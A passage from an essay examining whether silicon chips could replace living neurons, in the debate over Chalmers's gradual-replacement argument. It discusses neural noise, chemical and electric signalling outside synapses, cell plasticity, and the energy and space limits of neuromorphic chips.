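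Direct measurements also show that the noise is much larger than the chip's rounding errors. *Subthreshold voltage noise of rat neocortical pyramidal neurones* reports that the voltage of cells in slices of rat cortex fluctuated with a standard deviation of 0.19 millivolts when the cell was at −75 millivolts and 0.54 millivolts at −55 millivolts. These are about 125 and 350 times the 16-bit gap.

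Fluctuations in a working brain are larger still, though it is harder to tell how much of them is noise. Amsalem, Inagaki and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-threshold neuronal activity and the dynamical regime of cerebral cortex*, analyzed recordings from 47 neurons in mice that were remembering which way to lick. The fluctuations had standard deviations of 1.2 to 4.5 millivolts, but these include the effects of whatever signals the cells were receiving. London and colleagues tried to isolate the noise by calculating theoretically, from the 28 extra spikes they had observed, that such amplification must cause voltage variations of 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts that carry no information. They concluded that this part of the cortex probably relies mainly on firing rates, since so much noise would spoil any code that depended on exact spike times.

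Some neurons are more reliable. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from the middle layer of the mouse's whisker area while the animals moved their whiskers against objects. More than 70 percent of the spikes occurred in milliseconds-long periods after a touch. The number of spikes per touch varied less than if spikes occurred independently at random, and often as little as is mathematically possible for whole numbers of spikes. The simulations by Nolte and colleagues suggest how this reliability can coexist with chaos. When input arrived from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses, it briefly overrode the chaos, and neurons fired with millisecond precision in repeated runs.

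So engineers could not rely on one generous error margin for the whole brain. A part that replaced one of the touch neurons would have to keep time to well within a millisecond, at least just after a touch. Ordinary digital electronics can do that easily. All of the measured noise is far larger than the rounding error of a 16-bit chip, and the clock interval deserves more attention than the number of bits.

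### Is noise part of the job?

When Chalmers raised this reply at a 2023 talk by Godfrey-Smith, Godfrey-Smith answered that noise is itself a functional feature of living systems. Neurons also change through their own activity, and he expects the effects of both to "accumulate and compound." Comparing a neuron and its substitute over a single operation would leave out these accumulated effects. He therefore treats noise as another difference between living and artificial systems, not as a reason to relax the standard of sameness.

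He is right that noise affects when neurons fire. An integrate-and-fire neuron whose inputs hold it 1 millivolt below threshold never fires without noise. If noise with a standard deviation of about half a millivolt is added, the threshold is two standard deviations away and the cell fires occasionally. A noiseless chip in its place would therefore have the wrong firing rate. Real neurons do operate like this. In the recordings that Amsalem and colleagues analyzed, the cells that fired had average voltages between 6 and 25 millivolts below threshold, so they needed a fluctuation to fire.

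Most of those fluctuations reach the neuron from other cells, and a chip would receive them as well. It would have to supply only the noise that the neuron itself adds, much of which arises at synapses. Nolte and colleagues cite an estimate that, between some large cortical cells in a living brain, an arriving spike releases transmitter only about 10 percent of the time. A chip could use a physical source of randomness to release transmitter with the same probability. It would also have to make the noise depend on voltage, as the recordings from rat cortex show, and on recent activity where that matters. None of these requirements is unique to living matter, and if noise is part of a neuron's function, a part that reproduces the noise has that function too.

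In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), Godfrey-Smith mentions a subtler way a replacement might fail. Two systems can perform the same actions but differ in how much those actions vary from one time to the next. A hybrid whose chips were too regular might sign its name almost identically every time. Its behavior would have changed, even if each signature looked genuine. This would also suggest that the designers had left out some of the noise, which they could correct.

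### Divergence and drift

The argument from compounding is harder to answer, because small errors do compound in the cortex. But the brain's own noise compounds too, so we should compare how far the hybrid departs from the original brain with how far the original would depart from itself if one could run it twice from the same state. When Nolte and colleagues reran their model from the same state, the runs lost all resemblance in less than half a second. If a hybrid departs from the original no faster and no further than that, the difference is not evidence of a fault in the chips.

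A fault would show up as drift in the statistics. The hybrid's neurons might fire too often on average, or too much in step with one another. The person might react more slowly or stammer more often. It is harmless if Joe, the half-replaced man at the basketball game, shouts at a different moment than he would have with his original brain. But if he shouted half as often as before, game after game, his chips would be faulty.

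Chance differences in spike count grow with the square root of time, while a steady bias grows in proportion to time. A neuron that fires five times a second on average, with each spike independent of the others, fires about 18,000 times in an hour. Two runs of the same neuron would typically differ by about 190 spikes through chance alone. A chip that fires 1 percent too often adds about 180 spikes, so after an hour nobody could tell its fault from chance. After 100 hours, the chance difference has grown to only about 1,900 spikes, while the fault has added 18,000. Godfrey-Smith's talk of compounding covers both kinds of difference, but only a steady bias is a reason to think that the part has failed.

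Godfrey-Smith also expects differences to build up with each replacement. As silicon replaces more neurons, he writes, people "must behave more and more differently as well." Here too it matters whether the errors share a direction. If a million chips all fire 1 percent too often, the group's average rate is 1 percent too high, but if each chip is off by 1 percent in a random direction, the average is off by only about a thousandth of a percent.

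Shared errors are quite likely, since engineers would presumably build billions of chips to the same design. Every chip with the clock described above would fire slightly late, and every chip with the 16-bit fault would stop firing in the same circumstances. A small shared error might also have a large effect on a network. In the model built by Nolte and colleagues, changing the amount of calcium around the cells alters the chance of transmitter release at every synapse, which can shift the circuit from irregular, independent firing to synchronized activity. If every chip in a hybrid released transmitter a little too readily, the hybrid could also become synchronized, perhaps only once chips had replaced a large enough share of the neurons. The early replacements would then not reveal the problem. This seems to be the most serious version of Godfrey-Smith's worry.

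But nothing about silicon makes such a bias inevitable, and a shared bias is the easiest kind to find. Telling a 1 percent error in firing rate from chance takes about 40,000 spikes. A single neuron firing five times a second takes more than two hours to produce that many, but a thousand similar cells take eight seconds. Once engineers find a consistent error, they can adjust the design to remove it. Small errors peculiar to one chip would be much harder to detect, but they tend to cancel out.

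The evidence on random disturbances is mildly reassuring, because in two studies the details of cortical activity changed but the overall pattern held. When Ribeiro and colleagues added spikes to the mouse cortex, the effect spread widely but soon passed, and the variability of the surrounding network did not change. In the simulations of rat cortex, the voltages in two runs diverged quickly, but the number of spikes per neuron varied less than it would by chance. Neither study tested a constant bias lasting hours or days, which a badly designed set of chips would introduce.

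Digital hardware has come closer to a direct test of rounding errors. SpiNNaker, a computer built to simulate networks of neurons, uses fixed-point arithmetic, in which every number has a set number of digits after the point. Van Albada and colleagues used it to run a model of the cortex under one square millimeter of surface, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, and compared the results with those of NEST, a simulation program running on conventional high-performance computers. The network amplifies every small difference, so they did not expect the spike times to agree. Instead, they compared the distributions of firing rates, the irregularity of the firing and the correlations between neurons, and found that SpiNNaker could reach an accuracy similar to NEST's. For single neurons, they measured the steady lead or lag in spike times separately from the random scatter, a small-scale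 version of the distinction between drift and divergence. A later paper, *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware*, describes the agreement as excellent for both single neurons and the network.

*Towards a Bio-Inspired Real-Time Neuromorphic Cerebellum* reports a less tidy result from a model of the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. Arithmetic errors on SpiNNaker gradually pulled the simulated membrane voltages away from NEST's, but the firing rates never differed by more than 1.2 spikes per second. A difference that large might not matter in a cell that fires 50 times a second, but it is nearly a quarter of the rate of a cell that fires five times a second. Someone designing a replacement part would want to know whether the difference was a consistent bias.

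These comparisons support Chalmers on the narrow point about finite precision. Coarse arithmetic changes which spikes occur, but if implemented carefully, it need not change the statistics much. However, the cortical test simulated only ten seconds of activity, and its synapses did not learn, so it could not have revealed a slow drift. It also compared two digital machines solving the same simplified equation. If that equation omits something that real neurons send to their neighbors, both machines will have the same error, and comparing them will not reveal it.

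## Chemical signals and electric fields beyond the synapse

In the equation that both of those machines solved, neurons affect one another only through synapses. Real neurons also release molecules that diffuse through the surrounding tissue beyond individual synapses (volume transmission), pass ions and small molecules directly into adjoining cells, and generate electric fields. However accurately it computed, a chip wired only to a neuron's synapses would miss all of these effects.

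### Nitric oxide

Nitric oxide is a gas that some neurons make using an enzyme. Calcium, which enters a neuron when the cell is active, switches the enzyme on. According to *Production and diffusion model of Nitric Oxide for bioinspired spiking neural networks* (2023), the cerebral cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum contain cells that can produce it.

Most transmitters cannot cross a cell membrane, so they act on receptors on the outside of the cell. Nitric oxide molecules are small and nonpolar, so they can pass through fatty membranes as well as water. As *Structure based models of NO diffusion in the nervous system* explains, the gas therefore spreads equally in all directions, whatever cell structures lie in the way. Its best-known detector is an enzyme inside the receiving cell. When the gas binds to the enzyme's iron atom, the enzyme produces a messenger molecule that can alter ion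 channels and synapses. Technology Networks' *Why is a Molecule Necessary for Penile Erections Important for Brain Cell Communication?* describes research in which nitric oxide also changed the position of complexin, a protein at the synapse, and with it the amount of transmitter released.

How far the signal reaches depends on how fast the gas spreads and how soon the tissue destroys it. Around a small source that releases *Q* molecules per second, the steady concentration at distance *r* is

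C(r) = Q e^(−r/ℓ) / (4πDr), with ℓ = √(D/k).

Here D is the diffusion coefficient, about 3,300 square micrometers per second for nitric oxide, and k is the rate at which the gas breaks down. The length ℓ is the distance beyond which breakdown removes most of the signal. Estimates of the half-life of nitric oxide in brain tissue range from about a hundredth of a second to several seconds. With a half-life of a hundredth of a second, ℓ is about 7 micrometers; with one second, it is about 69. The cortex has roughly one synapse per cubic micrometer, so a sphere of the smaller radius contains about 1,400 synapses and one of the larger radius about 1.4 million. The gas reaches all of them, including those not wired to the cell that released it.

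### Monoamines, peptides, gap junctions and glia

Dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline are transmitters called monoamines. Neurons release dopamine from swellings along their axons, many of which do not face a receiving synapse. The dopamine drifts through the surrounding fluid until transporter proteins pump it back into cells. On the way, it binds to receptors on other cells and sets off reactions that change how easily those cells fire and how their synapses strengthen or weaken, often for seconds or longer.

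A single dopamine neuron can act on a great deal of tissue. Matsuda, Furuta and colleagues (2009), in *Single Nigrostriatal Dopaminergic Neurons Form Widely Spread and Highly Dense Axonal Arborizations in the Neostriatum*, traced individual dopamine axons in rats. On average, the branches of one axon spread through 2.7 percent of the striatum, a large structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. A part that replaced this neuron would have to release dopamine everywhere those branches reach.

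Neuropeptides are short chains of amino acids, such as oxytocin. A neuron assembles them in its cell body, packs them into containers called dense-core vesicles and can release them from many parts of its surface. They diffuse more slowly than dopamine but can last for minutes and act on receptors at very low concentrations. *Single-cell transcriptomic evidence for dense intracortical neuropeptide networks* (Smith, Sümbül and colleagues, 2019) examined gene activity in 22,439 neurons from the mouse cortex. Nearly all of them had active genes for at least one neuropeptide and at least one peptide receptor. This shows that the cells have the molecular machinery to send and receive peptide signals, but not how often they use it.

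Gap junctions carry electric current between cells, and their pores also let through small molecules, including some of the messengers that regulate a cell's chemistry. In *Synchronous Activity of Inhibitory Networks in Neocortex Requires Electrical Synapses Containing Connexin36*, Deans, Gibson and colleagues (2001) studied mice without the protein that forms most gap junctions between neurons. In slices of cortex from these mice, inhibitory neurons synchronized their firing much less closely, and over shorter distances, than in slices from normal mice. The experiment did not separate the effects of the current from those of the molecules.

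Astrocytes, the glial cells that contact thousands of synapses, have receptors for many transmitters. They respond with a rise in calcium and can release substances that act on neurons. Cao cites suggestive evidence from slices of the hippocampus that glutamate from glia can synchronize neighboring neurons. Researchers still dispute how many astrocytes release glutamate this way, but there is good evidence that astrocytes can control behavior. Mu, Bennett and colleagues (2019), in *Glia Accumulate Evidence that Actions Are Futile and Suppress Unsuccessful Behavior*, put young zebrafish in a virtual environment where swimming didn't move them forward. Calcium built up in the fish's astrocytes as their attempts failed, and the fish temporarily gave up. Disabling the astrocytes kept the fish from giving up, and artificially activating them made the fish stop swimming.

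### Cao's argument

Cao uses facts like these to argue against the assumption that a silicon chip could take over a neuron's role. She asks whether anything made of a different material could have the brain's organization, given the actual laws of nature. She doesn't dispute Chalmers's principle that systems with the same organization have the same experience.

Her argument begins with the requirement that the chip keep the neuron's input-output function, which includes every signal by which the neuron affects other cells or they affect it. Nitric oxide is one of these signals. Unlike an electrical signal, which arrives at a particular point, the gas enters the neuron from all sides and acts on structures inside it, and its effects differ from one part of the cell to another. A replacement would therefore have to detect the gas at many places, respond appropriately at each, and release it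 wherever the neuron would have.

Only certain substances bind nitric oxide quickly and reversibly at the concentrations found in the brain. An artificial part would also have to handle dopamine, peptides and the brain's other chemical signals without letting one reaction spoil another, and each added function rules out more materials. Cao uses color as an example. The brain's pinkish gray does nothing for its functioning, yet probably no set of materials that looks green could also do everything the brain does. If so, a green functional duplicate is impossible under the laws of nature. She concludes that very different materials are much less likely to be able to support the same mental states than philosophers have supposed.

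The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel accepts this argument in *AI and Consciousness* (2026). He adds that cell membranes contain tens of thousands of ion channels, which differ in their sensitivity to chemicals, and that many changes build up inside a cell without immediately making it fire. He writes that matching all of this probably requires "another biological neuron."

Ned Block raised similar doubts in a 2019 reply to the philosopher Michael Tye, who saw no reason silicon chips couldn't duplicate a neuron's input-output function. Block answered that some of the ways neurons transfer information "may be difficult or impossible to simulate in real time in a small space." His examples were transmitters that slowly spread into the fluid between cells and the many types of molecules that flow through gap junctions. He then granted the scenario for the sake of argument, because his main objection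 is that Chalmers's reasoning begs the question even if replacement is possible.

The replacement would need many detectors and release points, but it would not need the structures inside the neuron that nitric oxide acts on. When nitric oxide moves complexin, it affects other cells only by changing how much transmitter the neuron releases. A chip could measure the gas and adjust its own release by the same amount, without containing any complexin. That would preserve the neuron's local function, which is all that Chalmers's argument requires.

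As gas diffuses through tissue, its concentration outside a part depends on the starting concentration, on what happens elsewhere in the tissue, and on how much gas flows through each patch of the part's surface. If a replacement reproduces the neuron's surface flow, the gas outside it behaves exactly as it would around the neuron, whatever the part contains. The part must also let gas from other cells through, or take it in on one side and release it on the other, because a solid block of silicon would obstruct its diffusion to the tissue behind.

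Engineers also would not have to copy the position of every enzyme, though the outlets would have to be close together. By the formula above, moving a steady source from 10 to 11 micrometers away lowers the concentration by about 10 percent if the gas has a half-life of one second, and by about 20 percent if the half-life is a hundredth of a second.

The detectors would need to be extremely sensitive. *What is the real physiological NO concentration in vivo?* (Hall and Garthwaite, 2009) puts the normal concentration of nitric oxide between about 0.1 and 5 nanomoles per liter. At one nanomole per liter, a cubic micrometer contains 0.6 molecules on average, so a sensor of that size would have to respond to single molecules that arrive at random. But living cells face the same randomness, which gives designers some room for error.

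The last step of the argument is therefore the weakest. Cao shows that the part must be chemically active, which rules out many materials, including a bare silicon chip. But as with Chirimuuta's similar claim, it doesn't follow that only a neuron would work. An engineer could use separate components for separate chemicals, whereas a cell has to make them all from the products of its own metabolism. Nobody has shown that only a living cell can meet all the requirements together, although engineers haven't built a part that does.

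*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* mentions a different reply, that signals other than spikes only limit which algorithms could produce consciousness. On this view, the program for a digital mind would need variables for chemical concentrations as well as for spikes. That may well be correct for a brain that exists entirely as software, but the living neurons in a hybrid need actual molecules. The same distinction applies to Seth's suggestion that freely diffusing transmitters and electromagnetic fields might perform functions that are not computational. Software can approximate the transmitters and fields, but it cannot supply them to living cells.

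### How much the wiring leaves out

These channels would matter little if a neuron's wired connections accounted for nearly everything it does. Researchers can test this best in the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 neurons and a nearly complete wiring diagram.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, engineered worms so that light could activate one neuron at a time while a microscope recorded calcium in the others. They measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the head, and the results differed from what models based on the wiring predicted. Some mismatch was to be expected, because a wiring diagram doesn't show how strong each synapse is, or always whether it excites or inhibits. But they also tested mutant worms with a defect in the release of dense-core vesicles, which hold neuropeptides.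 Some responses seen in normal worms were missing in the mutants, often between neurons with no direct connection. Several of these responses normally began in less than a second. The measured map also predicted the worm's spontaneous brain activity better than the models based on anatomy did.

Two other groups mapped which peptides could carry such signals. Beets, Zels and colleagues (2023), in *System-wide mapping of peptide-GPCR interactions in C. elegans*, tested 55,384 possible pairings of peptides and receptors in cultured cells and found 461 in which the peptide activated the receptor. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, combined such data with records of which neurons make each peptide and each receptor. The resulting network is far denser than the network of synapses, but its connections are only possible ones, because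 two neurons with a matching peptide and receptor may be too far apart to signal this way or may never do so.

Later work found that the two maps also differ in overall structure. In *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) divided both the wiring diagram and the measured signals into clusters of closely linked neurons. The two sets of clusters did not match, except in the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ. The signaling hubs were also different neurons from the wiring hubs.

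Chips that copied only the worm's synapses would therefore produce the wrong activity within a second. It is uncertain how far this applies to people. The worm is about a millimeter long, so a peptide released in its head can reach a large share of its neurons, while the same molecule would reach only a tiny fraction of the neurons in a human brain. The gene activity in the mouse cortex suggests that mammals also use peptides widely, but no one has measured how much of a mammal's brain activity depends on peptides.

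### Electric fields and brain rhythms

When ions flow into a neuron at one place and out at another, the current returns through the fluid outside the cell and creates a small electric field. The field slightly changes the voltage across the membranes of nearby neurons, an effect called ephaptic coupling. This coupling needs no transmitter or receptor, because the membrane responds through the same voltage-sensitive channels that produce spikes.

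In *Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons*, Anastassiou, Perin and colleagues (2011) measured the effect in slices of rat cortex with twelve electrodes, some to generate fields and others to record from inside and around the cells. The fields changed the voltage in the cell body by less than 0.5 millivolts but strongly influenced when neurons fired, especially if the fields varied fewer than eight times a second.

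Fröhlich and McCormick (2010), in *Endogenous Electric Fields May Guide Neocortical Network Activity*, tested whether the electric field a network produces can affect the network's own activity, using slices of ferret cortex that produced a slow rhythm. They recorded the activity and immediately applied a field like the one such activity generates in a whole brain. This made the rhythm more regular, and reversing the field made it less regular.

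In *Slow periodic activity in the longitudinal hippocampal slice can self-propagate non-synaptically by a mechanism consistent with ephaptic coupling*, Chiang, Shivacharan and colleagues (2019) blocked both chemical synapses and gap junctions in slices of mouse hippocampus. Waves of slow activity still traveled at about 0.1 meters per second. They even crossed a complete cut through the tissue if the two pieces stayed close together.

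Ephaptic effects can also influence behavior, at least in insects. In *Non-synaptic inhibition between grouped neurons in an olfactory circuit*, Su, Menuz and colleagues (2012) studied smell neurons that sit side by side in the tiny hairs on a fruit fly's antenna. When one neuron responded briefly to an odor, it suppressed its neighbor's continuing response to another odor, although no synapse connects them. This suppression changed how flies responded to the odors.

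Those neurons share a cramped, electrically isolated compartment, and the slices were producing slow rhythms in which many cells act together. The fields are usually weaker in an awake cortex, where firing is less regular. A shift of half a millivolt is also no larger than the random fluctuations measured in single cortical cells. But a field pushes thousands of neighboring neurons in the same direction at once, so chips that omitted it would all err in the same direction.

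A chip that exchanged only digital messages would add nothing to the electric field. If such chips replaced half of the neurons that generate the field, it would be about half as strong, and this would affect the surviving neurons. Designers could prevent this by driving suitable currents between electrodes on the chip's surface. Electric current has the same effect whether it comes from an ion channel or a metal contact, so the field is in principle easier to supply than the chemicals. The chip would also have to conduct electricity roughly as the neuron did, since an insulator would distort fields from other cells.

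This larger-scale electrical activity is central to Godfrey-Smith's account of consciousness. He argues that nervous systems combine cell-to-cell signalling with large-scale rhythms, such as the brain waves that scalp electrodes detect. These rhythms are partly distinct from spikes because they arise largely from ion movements too weak to trigger one. He conjectures that the combination of signalling and rhythms makes felt experience possible. He also suggests that many influences shape the same overall pattern at once, which would explain why sights, bodily feelings and moods blend into a single experience.

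Part of his evidence comes from fruit flies. In a 2003 experiment, a shape moving past a fly evoked a rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles per second. The rhythm was sensitive to reward and became much weaker in a sleep-like state. In a 2020 experiment, flies saw a large and a small object that flickered at different rates. Their fast rhythms normally followed the flicker of the large object, which flies prefer. After the experimenters paired the small object with a reward, by using light to activate a reward circuit, the rhythms tended to follow the small object's flicker instead.

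These experiments link the rhythms to attention, but they don't show that the electric field causes attention. The rhythms might only reflect the coordinated activity of many cells, and chips with the right timing could preserve that coordination without a field. Block has also questioned how much the rhythms matter. Electric lights constantly expose people to flicker that could disturb the rhythms, so one might expect obvious effects on experience if they mattered a great deal. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question and leaves it open.

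In a partly replaced brain, the living cells may need the rhythm's electric field to behave normally, so the chips may have to help generate it. In an all-silicon brain, each chip could receive the field's effect as a number. Godfrey-Smith would object that a conscious system must physically have the large-scale activity, not just represent it. This objection concerns what consciousness requires and gives no reason to think that replacement would change behavior. He also allows that people might build a machine that physically has this kind of activity, and that it need not be alive or made of the same materials as an animal.

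### Living cells and chips in the same fluid

Chalmers's scenario already includes transducers and effectors for chemicals, and he would replace the glia too if they matter, which answers the objection that he considered only spikes. But the scenario leaves open how the artificial parts would work while some of the cells around them are still alive. A chip that replaces a neuron before the nearby astrocytes are replaced must release the chemicals those astrocytes detect and respond to the ones they release. Replacing the astrocytes first doesn't avoid the problem, because the artificial astrocytes must then support living neurons.

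Parts in a hybrid also have to use the brain's own chemicals, since close substitutes can have the wrong effects. Cao points out that neurons respond to both adenosine and guanosine, two similar molecules whose effects only partly overlap. A chip that released guanosine in place of adenosine would therefore affect neighboring neurons differently.

A chip that releases real transmitter would have to recover it from the surrounding fluid, as living synapses and astrocytes do, or receive fresh supplies, because a sealed store would run out within days. If a chip replacing a neuron has 10,000 output synapses, fires five times a second, and releases a packet of 3,000 molecules at a tenth of its synapses with each spike, it uses 15 million molecules a second. A day's supply, dissolved at one mole per liter, would fill a sphere about 16 micrometers across, roughly the size of a neuron's cell body.

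Recycling works for dopamine and glutamate, but not for every signal. Nitric oxide is too reactive to store as a gas, so a part would have to make it on demand or store it in a larger molecule that can release it. Enzymes destroy neuropeptides after release, so the part would need a steady supply of new ones. Chemists already make peptides without living cells, though not in a device the size of a neuron, so the laws of nature allow peptides to be made artificially. Researchers have also connected artificial devices to living cells using dopamine, so at least one of these chemical links already exists in a simple form.

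Gap junctions are harder to replace because each of the two connected cells supplies half of the channel. For molecules to pass as before, an artificial part would need a patch of membrane with the right proteins, and behind it a fluid with the right mixture of ions and messengers. An electrode inside the neighboring cell could replace the current but not the molecules. The edge of the part might then have to contain biological material, even if its interior were silicon. This does not rule out Chalmers's scenario, because the part no longer needs a biological edge once the neighboring cell is also a chip.

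The same reasoning applies to diffusing chemicals. Once chips have replaced every cell that uses a certain peptide, the chips can exchange numbers instead of the peptide. The final all-silicon brain therefore avoids most of the chemical problem. It still has to interact with the body, since nitric oxide and dopamine also act on blood vessels, but Chalmers already keeps transducers between the brain and the body.

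Most hybrids of chips and living neurons would have to handle diffusing chemicals, and how hard that is depends on the order of replacement. If engineers replaced neurons scattered at random through the brain, nearly every chip would have living neighbors until close to the end. If they enlarged one solid region, only the chips near its edge would need to handle a diffusing chemical. If nitric oxide has a range of 69 micrometers, that edge makes up about 4 percent of the volume of a spherical region one centimeter across. Even then, the remaining living cells would have to receive normal signals, and a single dopamine axon can branch through a region containing many thousands of cells. Replacing that neuron early would require dopamine outlets all along its branches, and leaving it until last would require detectors on every chip its dopamine reaches.

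## Neurons as living cells, and the limits of space, time and energy

A part that sent and received all of these signals correctly today could still respond incorrectly next year, because a living neuron keeps changing how it responds. The part would have to change in the same way for as long as the person lived. It would also have to fit where the neuron was and run without overheating the brain.

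### How a neuron changes itself

The fastest changes happen at synapses. When a synapse is active while the receiving cell is already strongly excited, calcium flows in and switches on enzymes that add receptors to the membrane, so the next spike to arrive there has a larger effect. Other patterns of activity remove receptors. Many of these changes fade within hours unless the cell makes new proteins, which it does when chemical signals travel from the active synapses to the nucleus and switch on genes. The cell's shape changes too. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex sit on spines, tiny bumps on the dendrites that can grow or disappear within days. In a young brain, whole branches extend and retract.

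A neuron also regulates its own excitability. After a day or two of unusually low activity, it strengthens its excitatory synapses, and after too much activity, it weakens them. Cao notes that glia contribute by releasing a protein called TNF-alpha.

A small mistake in copying these rules could become serious over time. Suppose a chip strengthens one synapse by 0.1 percent more each day than the neuron would have. After ten years, that synapse is about 38 times as strong as it should be. If the chip also copied the neuron's self-regulation, it would weaken its synapses whenever it became too active, which would keep its average firing rate about right. But this would not restore the relative strengths of the synapses, which are thought to store much of what a person has learned.

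Godfrey-Smith contrasts living systems, which change through their own activity, with computers, which engineers design to change as little as possible in use "except when this changeability is programmed in." A replacement part needs only this programmed changeability. A computer training a neural network, for instance, changes millions of stored connection strengths as it runs.

Chirimuuta cites a stronger claim by Michael Conrad, who argued in 1989 that a programmable machine could replace the brain only if the malleability of biological structure played no part in adaptive behavior. But a chip can keep a record of a neuron's branches and update it to match how they would have grown. Two chips can form a new connection by adding an entry to a table. A chip needs to grow physically only where it meets living cells, because a living axon that grows toward it must find somewhere to form a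 synapse, and the chip must sometimes reach a cell that it did not touch before.

The chip would also have to help neighboring cells change normally. Cao points out that neurons grown in a dish produce unusual sets of receptors because the growth factors around them differ from those in a brain. A chip that failed to supply the right growth factors might gradually alter the cells next to it, even if every spike it sent them was correct. Nobody yet knows all the rules that a human neuron follows over decades, so nobody could program them into a chip. This gap in knowledge gives no reason to think that the laws of nature forbid such a chip.

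### Spikes that may protect the cell

Chintaluri and Vogels (2023) propose in *Metabolically regulated spiking could serve neuronal energy homeostasis* that neurons sometimes fire to protect themselves from damage caused by their own energy supply.

Cells get energy from a molecule called ATP, which turns into ADP when used. Structures called mitochondria turn ADP back into ATP with the help of electrons that pass along a chain of proteins. A neuron that receives little input uses little ATP, so ADP runs short and the chain stalls. Electrons then leak out and form reactive oxygen species, which can damage the cell. Firing a spike turns ATP into ADP, which gets the chain moving again. Very heavy energy use also produces reactive oxygen species, so a neuron in that state should fire less.

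Chintaluri and Vogels explored this hypothesis only with computer models. Low energy use raises reactive oxygen species in other types of cell, but they acknowledge that nobody has observed this in neurons. Their evidence is indirect. For example, earlier experiments on neurons that help fruit flies fall asleep linked reactive oxygen species to a change in a potassium channel that makes the cells fire faster. They also propose tests that could refute the idea. They predict that Purkinje cells, neurons in the cerebellum that fire without input, would accumulate ATP and reactive oxygen species and die sooner if experimenters silenced them.

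If the hypothesis is right, some spikes depend on how much energy the neuron has recently used. A chip has no mitochondria to protect, but it would still have to fire these spikes because they affect other cells. The models suggest that it could do this by using a number to represent the neuron's metabolic state. Chintaluri and Vogels simulated a network of 10,000 simple neurons, each with its own number of this kind. When a neuron had surplus energy, the number produced a current that pushed it toward firing. After they switched off the outside input, the network fell silent and then became active again on its own.

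### Generative entrenchment

In brains, the same molecules often both keep cells alive and carry signals. For instance, neurons and astrocytes release ATP as a signal, and lactate, a product of breaking down sugar, is both a fuel and a messenger. Cao concludes that evolution has left the brain's metabolism and its information processing "inextricably intertwined."

She draws on generative entrenchment, an idea that the philosopher William Wimsatt introduced in 1986. Evolution adds new functions to whatever already exists. Once many later functions depend on an early feature, changing that feature disrupts all of them, so it persists even if it began as an accident. Similarly, a country may have chosen the distance between its rails arbitrarily, but once it has built trains, bridges and stations to fit, it can't change that distance without changing them too.

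Chirimuuta argues that limited resources give us reason to expect such entanglement. Neurons take a lot of resources to build and run, so evolution favored signals that use few, and one way to make such a signal is to reuse a reaction that the cell already performs. She illustrates the entanglement with two codes that use a person's forearm. A code that counts every angle of the arm conveys much more than the single bit conveyed by "up" or "down", but it is harder to transfer to an object that doesn't bend.

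Entrenchment explains why evolution could not easily separate signalling from metabolism. Evolution had to proceed by small changes, and the animal had to survive each one. An engineer can remove a whole neuron, along with everything that depends on its internal chemistry. In a neuron, calcium triggers the release of transmitter, helps to switch on genes and adjusts energy production, so blocking one of these effects might upset the others. A chip could use a separate component for each effect that matters to other cells and leave out the rest. So even though the two processes are intertwined in brains, a device might still be able to separate them.

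Entanglement does matter where the chip meets living tissue. Active neurons take up glucose and oxygen, exchange lactate with astrocytes and cause nearby blood vessels to widen. A chip that did none of this would change the supplies reaching the cells around it. Cao and a colleague proposed in 2008 that blood flow may also influence how neurons process information.

Cao also cites Wimsatt's warning against assuming that only what crosses a system's boundary matters to its behavior. This is good advice for explaining how a neuron works, but Chalmers's scenario requires a replacement part to match only what crosses the boundary. The warning is still useful to a designer, who could easily overlook lactate or heat when listing what crosses the boundary. The more entangled the brain is, the longer that list will be.

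### A neuron's share of power and space

A part that did all of this would also need room and energy. Thagard (2022), in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, gives the brain's power use as about 20 watts, its weight as 3 pounds and its number of neurons as about 86 billion. The average neuron's share of the power is

20 W ÷ (8.6 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 0.23 nanowatts.

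A 3-pound brain has a volume of about 1.3 liters, or 1.3 × 10¹⁵ cubic micrometers, so the average share of the space is

1.3 × 10¹⁵ µm³ ÷ (8.6 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 15,000 µm³,

the volume of a cube 25 micrometers wide. Goriely's wider range for the number of neurons gives between 0.20 and 0.33 nanowatts and a cube between 24 and 28 micrometers wide. These shares include glia and blood vessels, so a part that replaced only the neuron would get less. On the other hand, neurons in the cortex are more spread out than average. At 10,000 per cubic millimeter, each one's share is a cube 46 micrometers wide.

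Thagard cites IBM's TrueNorth chip, which runs a million artificial neurons on 70 milliwatts. That is 70 nanowatts per neuron, about 300 times a biological neuron's share of the brain's power. Enough of these chips to provide 86 billion neurons would use 6 kilowatts. Inside a skull, that would heat 3 pounds of tissue by more than a degree per second if the blood did not carry the heat away. Fewer artificial neurons would be tolerable, since 14 million would add only about a watt.

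Machines newer than TrueNorth, which dates from 2014, are not necessarily closer to the target. Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, has up to 1.15 billion artificial neurons and a maximum power of 2,600 watts, or 2.3 microwatts per neuron. That is nearly 10,000 times a biological neuron's share of the brain's power, although the figure is the peak for a whole machine and not for a bare chip. The artificial neurons in both systems are also far simpler than real ones.

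Space is less of a problem for the electronics than Thagard suggests. He objects that silicon chips are much larger than groups of neurons and would be hard to connect to them inside the skull. The TrueNorth chip, at about 4.3 square centimeters, is far larger than a neuron, but it holds a million artificial neurons, so each takes up the equivalent of a square only 21 micrometers wide. The working layer of a chip is also very thin. This calculation doesn't include space for chemical sensors, transmitter stores or a power supply.

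Unlike a cube, a real neuron also has branches that reach thousands of contacts, some of them far away, and chips are poor at imitating this. Cao quotes the neuroscientist David Marr's remark that conventional electronics restricts wiring more or less to two dimensions. Engineers can partly compensate with speed. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, so a wire that carries a billion bits per second can transmit 27 million spikes per second. If each neuron spikes five times per second, the wire could serve more than five million neurons. Speed would not help with connections to living cells, though, because each contact has to be in the right place.

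### How much computing one neuron takes

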